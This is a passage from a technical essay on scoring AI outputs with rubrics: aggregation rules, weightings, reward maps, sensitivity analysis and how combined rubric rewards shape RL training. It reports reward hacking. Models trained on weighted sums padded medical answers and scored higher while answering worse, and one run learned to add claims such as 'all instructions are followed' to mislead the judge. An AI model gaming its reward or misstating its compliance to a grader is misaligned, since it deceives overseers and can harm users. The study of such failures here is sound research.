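None of these steps can show that the rubric measures quality. If every criterion rewarded length in some way, the system with the longest answers could rank first under every weight, rule and map, and two judges could agree on every verdict. The OECD makes the same point about composite indicators and says that a sound theoretical framework matters most.

Outside evidence has to be independent of the rubric's criteria. Cao and colleagues had six people score 90 financial research runs from three models without knowing which model produced each run. Their scores put the models in the expected order. But they scored the runs on three of the benchmark's own rubric metrics, so the result supports the judge more than the rubric. Testing the rubric would mean asking experts which result they would rather use, or checking whether the work succeeded.

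Outside evidence can also support one reward map over another, but it must measure how much better one response is. A count of expert preferences doesn't, because experts comparing A with B would presumably prefer each on half the prompts, whether B's bad answers were a minor nuisance or a disaster. Editing time, money lost or the rate of completed tasks would distinguish these cases.

### An invented example with four systems

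The following data are invented. Four systems called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each answered 100 prompts. The rubric asks whether a response is correct, is complete, cites sources and uses plain language. Each code gives the four verdicts in that order, with 1 for met and 0 for unmet. Within each row, every prompt has the same verdicts.

| Prompts | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
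| 40 | 1110 | 1111 | 1111 | 1000 |
| 12 | 1110 | 1111 | 0001 | 1000 |
| 8 | 1110 | 0001 | 1111 | 1000 |
| 40 | 1110 | 0001 | 0001 | 1000 |

With equal weights and no reward map, Ash scores 0.75, Birch 0.64, Cedar 0.61 and Dogwood 0.25.

Dominance determines the order of two of the six pairs. On every prompt, Ash meets every criterion that Dogwood meets. Birch and Cedar each beat the other on some prompts, but every response from either model is either perfect or meets only the plain-language criterion. Birch has 52 perfect responses and Cedar has 48, so no increasing rule or map can put Cedar ahead.

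For the other pairs, suppose the developers agreed beforehand on weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and exponents from 1 to 4. They also agreed to try the weighted mean both with and without a gate that gives incorrect responses zero. Birch and Cedar stay ahead of Dogwood everywhere in this range. Ash and Birch do not keep their order, and these are the exponents at which Birch overtakes Ash:

| Weight of plain language | Without the gate | With the gate |
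|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.27 |
| 0.40 | Birch leads throughout | 1.28 |

Cedar also overtakes Ash, at an exponent of 2.42 with equal weights and no gate.

Next comes the resampling. The bootstrap standard error of an average lead has a simple formula, the standard deviation of the differences between the two systems divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so this example needs no simulation. With equal weights and no gate, Ash's lead over Birch is as follows:

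| Exponent | Ash's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.037 to 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.013 | −0.079 to 0.104 |
| 3 | −0.106 | −0.202 to −0.009 |
| 4 | −0.205 | −0.303 to −0.108 |

Ash is clearly ahead at exponents below about 1.4, and Birch is clearly ahead above about 2.9. Between those values, 100 prompts are too few to tell which model is ahead.

Birch leads Cedar by 0.03, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.095. Resampling the two systems separately would have given a wider interval, from −0.074 to 0.134. Because both systems have the same two possible scores, changing the map rescales the lead and its standard error equally. Birch therefore stays ahead under every map, but the pair remains a statistical tie and the lead may be due to chance. Separating them would take nearly 480 prompts with the same pattern of results.

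Suppose a second judge agrees with the first about every system except Dogwood. It finds that all but five of Dogwood's responses in the last row, 95 in total, are also complete and cite sources. Dogwood's score rises from 0.25 to 0.725, and it goes from trailing Birch by 0.39 to leading by 0.085, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.156. The developers read the disputed responses and find that the software had sent the first judge only the opening of each long answer. After they fix this, Ash still dominates Dogwood. Dogwood leads Birch on the plain scale, but Birch overtakes it at an exponent of 1.89.

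In each of the three ways to split the four criteria into halves, the half without the plain-language criterion puts Ash ahead of Birch, 1.00 to 0.52, and the half with it puts Birch ahead, 0.76 to 0.50. The order therefore depends on that criterion, which gives Birch credit for expressing wrong answers clearly. If the developers decide that this credit is a mistake, they should keep the gate. With the gate, Ash leads on the plain scale under every permitted weighting, and only the choice of exponent can reverse the order.

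Finally, an editor who does not know which system wrote each response edits them all to a publishable standard. A perfect response takes no time, one of Ash's takes 12 minutes, and one whose only merit is plain language takes 20 because the editor has to start again. The average is 12.0 minutes for Ash and 9.6 for Birch, a difference of 2.4 minutes with an interval from 0.4 to 4.4. As a share of 20 minutes, the three kinds of response save 1, 0.40 and 0. Cubing their scores gives 1, 0.42 and 0.02, so an exponent of about 3 fits this editor's needs well, and Birch is the better choice. Someone who sends out responses unedited and can tolerate a missing detail but not a wrong answer would need different evidence, which might favor Ash.

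The results fall into four groups:

| Result | Meaning | Pairs in the example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system leads across the range, beyond the margin of error and with both judges | Robust order | Ash and Dogwood | Publish the order |
| Each system leads beyond the margin of error somewhere in the range | The order depends on a value judgment | Ash and Birch, Ash and Cedar | Publish the flip point and choose a map for the intended use |
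| The interval includes zero throughout the range | Order within noise | Birch and Cedar | Report a tie or add prompts |
| The order changes with the judge, or with half the criteria for no defensible reason | Possible fault in the judge or rubric | Dogwood and Birch, Dogwood and Cedar | Read the disputed verdicts, fix the fault and start again |

A pair can belong to more than one group. Dogwood and Birch moved to the second after the repair.

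### How many weightings favor each system

Another option is to report the share of weightings under which each system wins. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced this approach in *SMAA* for groups of decision makers who have not stated their preferences. It finds the weights that would make each option the best, rather than asking for weights in advance. Later versions also calculate a rank acceptability index, which is the share of weightings that put an option in a given place, and a pairwise winning index, which *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) defines as how often one option beats another.

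If the gate is not applied and every permitted weighting in the example is equally likely, the weight of plain language exceeds $w$ with probability $((0.4-w)/0.2)^3$. With untransformed scores, Birch overtakes Ash when that weight passes 0.324, so Ash ranks first under about 95% of weightings and Birch under the other 5%. Squaring the scores lowers Ash's share to 64%, and cubing them lowers it to zero. A share of weightings therefore means little unless the report also states the reward map.

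*DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data science agents, scores reasoning, code and final results, and tried all 66 ways of dividing the weight among the three in steps of 0.1. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 came first in 60 of them, and MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the six that gave code the most weight. Teams don't pick their priorities at random from this grid, so Claude's 91% share of first places is not the probability that it is the better agent. For a team that cares almost entirely about code, the six weightings that put MiMo-V2-Pro first are the relevant ones.

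*LivingArena* (2026), in which models write questions to test each other, reports the top five models at several weightings of the answering and questioning scores. GPT-5.5 is first at every weighting tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview is second when only answering counts and fifth at all the other weightings, so it ranks second only if the questioning score gets little or no weight.

Sensitivity analysis asks which choice matters most. Vary all the choices together, and let $Y$ be the resulting lead and $X_i$ one of the choices. The share of the variation in the lead that comes from $X_i$ alone is

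$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

We can compare Ash and Birch under eight rewards by combining an exponent of 1 or 4, a weight of 0.2 or 0.4 for plain language, and the mean with or without the gate. The exponent accounts for 61% of the variation in the lead, the weight for 33%, the gate for 3%, and interactions for the remaining 3%. The developers should focus their discussion on the exponent, since settling whether to use the gate would barely reduce the uncertainty.

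### Whether a wide range makes every ranking look fragile

A critic could object that this test is unfair, because anyone who tries enough formulas can make any ranking look arbitrary. This is partly true. Foster and colleagues prove that if the range includes every possible weighting, the only pairs of models that keep their order are those in which one dominates the other.

However, many comparisons pass even that test. In data on 177 countries, 69.7% of pairs kept their order under all possible weights, and about 92% had an $r$ of at least 25%. The pairs whose order depended on the weights were concentrated among countries with similar scores. Only four of the 45 pairs in the top ten kept their order under all weights.

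The range should not include every weighting. Seth and McGillivray argue for excluding weightings that put all the weight on one component, because an index with several components is supposed to reflect them all. The same reasoning rules out an exponent of 50 for a rubric whose users benefit from partial answers. A developer should include a setting only if they can describe a user for whom it would be sensible.

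Choosing the range in advance matters because a critic could otherwise widen it until a favored system loses first place, and a developer could narrow it until the order looks secure. Flip points are less vulnerable to this than summary measures such as $r$. On the plain scale, Ash's $r$ against Birch is 50% if weights must stay between 0.2 and 0.4, and 10% if any weights are allowed. The flip is at a plain-language weight of 0.324 in both cases, so readers can judge whether that weight is reasonable.

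### What to publish

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models adjust their tone and confidence to the prompt, is a good example of how to report these tests. It states that the same four models ranked highest and the same two ranked lowest under every composite rule tried. It adds that the order within the top three is an artefact of the weights, and that those models' bootstrap intervals overlap heavily anyway.

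A report on a rubric-based ranking should include:

- the criterion scores for every response, with the weights, the aggregation rule, the reward map and the treatment of failed runs
- the range of alternatives, the reason for each limit, and a statement that the developers chose it before seeing the results
- the pairs that dominance settles, and the flip points for the others, at least among the leading systems
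- paired intervals for the leads under the main formula and at the ends of the range, with ties shown as ties
- the results with a second judge and with halves of the criteria, including any faults the developers found and repaired
- the outside evidence, how the developers collected it, and which uses it represents

The criterion scores are the most valuable item because they let readers rerun the ranking with weights and a reward map that suit a use the developers didn't consider.

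## Training on the combined reward

A leaderboard ranks existing responses, but in training the scoring formula also shapes the responses the model writes next. The effect of a small flaw in the formula can therefore grow with each update.

### What group normalization cancels

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

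$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In the lease example, the weighted sum and the min-normalized score rank two systems in opposite orders. But on any one prompt, one score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, so without clipping they would give identical advantages in training.

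Curvature does not cancel. Suppose a group has three responses with combined scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. These are their advantages:

| Reward map | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | −1.36 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Plain score | −1.22 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Fourth power | −0.77 | −0.64 | 1.41 |
| Pass mark 0.9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |

The square root makes the half-right response more likely, and the fourth power makes it less likely, although both put the three responses in the same order.

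### Where training leads

Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. They maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$, the best possible trained model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Adding a constant to the reward again changes nothing, but doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Here is the optimum for the same three responses with $\beta = 0.25$:

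| Combined score | Starting model | Trained on the square root | Trained on the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 53% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 43% | 84% |

The sharpened reward looks much better here only because the starting model already gives the perfect response 10% of the time. Suppose it instead gives the worst response 50% of the time, the half-right one 49.9% and the perfect one 0.1%. After training with the square root, the model gives the half-right response 94% of the time. With the fourth power, it gives the perfect response only 5% of the time and still gives the worst one 42% of the time, because the half-right response earns almost no reward. Even the 5% is optimistic, because a group of eight responses from the starting model would include a perfect one less than 1% of the time, so the algorithm would rarely have one to reinforce.

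### Rewarding the best of several responses

If a user will choose among several drafts, a developer may want to reward the best of $k$ responses instead of the average one. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that with a KL penalty this has the same optimum as ordinary training on a transformed reward:

$$S(r) = k\int_{-\infty}^{r} F(u)^{k-1}\,du$$

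Here $F(u)$ is the share of the trained model's responses to the prompt whose reward is at most $u$. A slightly better response raises the maximum only if the other $k-1$ responses all score lower, which happens with probability $F(u)^{k-1}$. The slope of $S$ is therefore close to zero for poor responses and rises to $k$ for the best ones, so $S$ is convex. If the trained model's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, $S(r)$ would equal $r^k$, so rewarding the best of four responses would be the same as training on the fourth power of the reward.

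The map also differs between prompts, so the same score produces a larger reward on a hard prompt than on an easy one. For a pass-fail reward, the transformation multiplies the reward for success by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the trained model's success rate on that prompt. With $k=4$, the multiplier is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at 90%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this multiplier. A developer using GRPO would instead have to vary the strength of the KL penalty between prompts, which Matrenok and colleagues show is equivalent for ordinary reward maximization.

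Their title uses "sharpening" in a different sense, to mean that a model concentrates on the few solutions it already finds easily. Rewarding the best of $k$ reduces this because it directs training toward prompts the model usually fails.

### Errors among the top responses

The exponential in the optimum also determines which mistakes in a reward do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward has the same spread but may put some responses in the wrong order. A mistake at reward $u$ then has a weight proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$.

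With $\beta = 0.1$, training on a correct reward gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the reward's order for the worst fifth of responses changes that average by less than 0.0001, while reversing it for the best fifth lowers the average to 0.85. A rubric that reliably identifies bad answers but gives good and excellent ones the same score can therefore be a poor training reward.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare strong responses to the same prompt and add criteria to the rubric that distinguished them. Scores from the original rubrics matched a reference judge's preference on 40.3% of pairs of strong responses, with ties counted as errors. Four rounds of refinement raised this to 49.2%. On weaker responses, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%.

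They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts, always using a weighted average as the reward. The model's win rate against Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the original rubrics, 31.4% with the refined ones, and 34.4% with rubrics refined by comparing responses from a more diverse set of models. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, but the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Accuracy among good responses was slightly lower with the diverse set, at 47.9%, so it does not explain the whole gain.

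### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how the aggregation rule affects training while the criteria stay the same. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, with eight responses per prompt and three random seeds. They used two measures:

- **Coverage** is the ordinary HealthBench score, from criteria written for each conversation.
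- **Appropriateness** is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. For example, one criterion asks whether the response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, scored both. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

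The edit test showed signs of this problem before training. Naming a concrete item raised the score far more than deleting the key recommendation lowered it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points, because no criterion prohibited it. The same edit lowered the score by 1.4 points when the criteria were grouped, and by 5.8 points when the groups also had failure clauses.

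Under a weighted sum, the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet, so the easiest way to raise the score is to meet the easy criteria. Grouping changes this incentive because a group adds to the score only when all its criteria are met. Improving on one criterion therefore helps most when the model already usually meets the others in its group. Suppose 12 equally weighted, independent criteria are split into four groups of three, and the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Under the sum, the expected score rises by 0.008 regardless of how often the model meets the other criteria. With groups, it rises by 0.020 if the model meets each of the other two criteria in the group 90% of the time, but by only 0.001 if it meets each of them 20% of the time.

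#### The controls

These are the average results over three seeds:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
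| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Whole rubric rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the decline. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicates did not help either. A strong KL penalty preserved appropriateness, mostly by preventing the model from changing. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), the model trained on the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while the model trained on the rewritten groups scored 48.0 and 30.5.

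The benefit does not seem to depend on requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group. Giving each group partial credit on a four-level scale worked as well, and the holistic score had no formal requirement that any criteria be met together. None of these rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

Without a KL penalty, all of these rewards still left appropriateness at least 17 points below the untrained model. The study describes this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers miss many criteria. But supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as the rewritten groups. A model of this size can evidently improve on both measures, although fine-tuning lost 5.7 points on the medical exam benchmark MedQA.

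#### Other domains and other judges

To compare domains, the study used the same four questions to assess every response, including whether it contained only useful material. By this measure, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In the one seed reported, grouping the original criteria recovered 11.0 points in medicine and 7.6 in dialogue, but only 2.6 in science.

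Science criteria often require a derivation, so a model cannot meet them just by naming an item. In the edit test, naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers, compared with 37 of 300 medical ones. The science models instead lost points for appropriateness by adding correct but unrequested material. Rewriting the groups recovered 7.5 points there, so wording mattered as well as aggregation. Science rubrics also average 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. The improvement in writing remains unexplained.

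The judges disagreed about how much harm the weighted sum did. Two of them compared answers from the untrained and trained models without seeing a rubric. This table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent decisions:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
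| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the more complete answers despite their length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. The two judges also disagreed about whether training with the rewritten groups improved medical answers. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80.2% of the medical comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 33.1%.

The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when a third judge, from the same family as the training judge, scored the answers. All three judges' scores therefore show a decline in medicine, but its size is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians almost as well as other physicians did (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but no physicians evaluated the trained models' answers.

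### Missing criteria or the wrong formula

Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) had already reported that rubric training can make answers worse. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, they found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. They attributed this to rubrics that leave out important ways an answer can fail.

The medical experiments support both explanations. Regrouping the same criteria raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, which cannot be due to a change in the rubric's requirements. But keeping the weighted sum and adding one criterion raised it to 34.2. That criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Adding it to the rewritten groups raised their result from 36.8 to 43.1. The study does not count this addition as part of its method because the criterion measures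 nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. This overlap is a fair reason not to claim the gain, but it is also evidence that the original rubrics left out something important.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* separates the two explanations more directly. Its method, GEAR, lowers a criterion's score when a criterion it depends on seems to have failed. Let $p_i$ be the judge's probability that the response meets criterion $i$. Each criterion $j$ that it depends on has a retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$, which is the share of the credit that remains if $j$ fails. The adjusted probability is

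$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion applies only if the other holds. In the earlier example of finding a paper and its author's email address, suppose the judge gives the paper a probability of 0.1 and the address 0.9. If finding the right paper is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted probability for the address is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

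The study trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with different aggregation rules and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Hard gating on the same dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |

Better wording therefore accounts for a little over half of the average gain, and better aggregation for the rest. In a blind test on 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's response to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. GEAR needs a correct map of the dependencies. When the links in the map were randomly rearranged, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, below the 56.7 it reached with the plain sum.

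Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, but requiring all the criteria in a group to be met together helped in the medical study. This may be because gates magnify errors in verdicts on individual criteria, whereas the judge in the medical study read each group as a whole and gave it one verdict.

### Strict rewards and missing signal

Strict rewards limit compensation but produce ties. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. Two training experiments led to opposite conclusions about whether compensation or ties are the worse problem.

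He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a method called RIFL. They compared an all-or-nothing reward, the fraction of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. The results are the percentages of test prompts on which a response met every criterion:

| Reward | Single-turn instructions | Multi-turn conversations | System prompts | Average |
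|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The untrained model averaged 51.4. He et al. report an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward and call its performance moderate, but its three category scores average 52.8, the lowest of the trained models. The fractional reward did clearly best on multi-turn conversations. The benchmark uses all-or-nothing scoring, so the comparison favors the all-or-nothing reward and does not show which model's responses would be more useful when partial success has value.

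In early runs, the model also learned to add statements that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such statements and one against responses that break off early.

The strict reward did much worse for Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. Another, token-F1, gave partial credit for overlapping words. A third used token-F1 but gave 0.1 to a correctly formatted answer with no overlap. These are the averages over three seeds on seven benchmarks after at most 180 training steps:

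| Reward | Exact match | Token-F1 | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Token-F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 |
| Token-F1 with a 0.1 floor | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 |

Training on the exact-match reward gave the lowest exact-match score in all three seeds. It also gave the lowest average on the measure in the final column, which none of the rewards had used. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of coming last in all three seeds. The result also depends on where the comparison stops, since the exact-match reward came last in only two seeds when each ran to its own full length.

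Jayadas and colleagues suggest that ties caused the problem. At the start of training, just under 5% of answers were exact matches. If every answer had a 5% chance of being right, all five answers in a group would tie at zero 77% of the time. At the 20% rate the models reached later, all five would tie about a third of the time. They did not record how often groups tied, so this remains a hypothesis.

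The exact-match reward also gave the model no reason to finish an answer it was likely to get wrong. On multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, the model trained on exact match ended 22.8% of its attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on token-F1 and 5.0% for the one trained on token-F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was the most accurate.

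The two studies' results may differ because their models had different success rates before training. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts, so many groups would contain both successes and failures. The small search model almost always failed. This fits the three-response example, where the sharpened reward helped only when the perfect response was already fairly common. But the tasks and models differ in many other ways, and neither study varied the starting success rate.

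A developer can check this before training by sampling a few groups of responses and counting the ties. If most groups tie, the reward needs partial credit. A weighted sum over every criterion can provide it, but so can partial credit within a few groups of criteria, which gave the same appropriateness in the medical study. That study's single-group reward gave identical scores in about two thirds of response groups. This lowered coverage from 35.0 to 33.5 but did not lower appropriateness, so a reward with many ties can still train a model reasonably well.

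### When the weights matter little

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained AI agents to use software tools safely. The reward was a weighted average of four scores, for choosing safe tools, giving them safe inputs, responding safely and being helpful. The paper compared one set of fixed weights with weights that a language model chose for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights changed safety by +0.1 to +3.0 points and the ability to use tools by −1.0 to +0.8 points.

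Removing one of the four scores entirely usually had a larger effect:

| Score removed | Change in safety | Change in tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response | −12.0 | Almost none |
| Safe choice of tools | −5.7 | Almost none |
| Safe tool inputs | +6.2 | −3.8 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | −2.1 |

The weighting comparison covers only two sensible schemes, so it does not show that any weights would work. Its result agrees with the medical study, where changing the weights hardly affected the result of training on a sum. Adjusting the scores before summing them can matter more. In training runs by Fan and colleagues, clipping extreme criterion scores worked better than using the raw scores.

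Loye and colleagues also tried coarser rewards, including one that checked only whether the agent refused and which tools it used. For Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 24.2% with that reward and to 15.9% with the detailed rubric. With GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarse rewards they tried left the model repeating text or unable to call tools. The rubric reduced its failure rate from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved its tool use.
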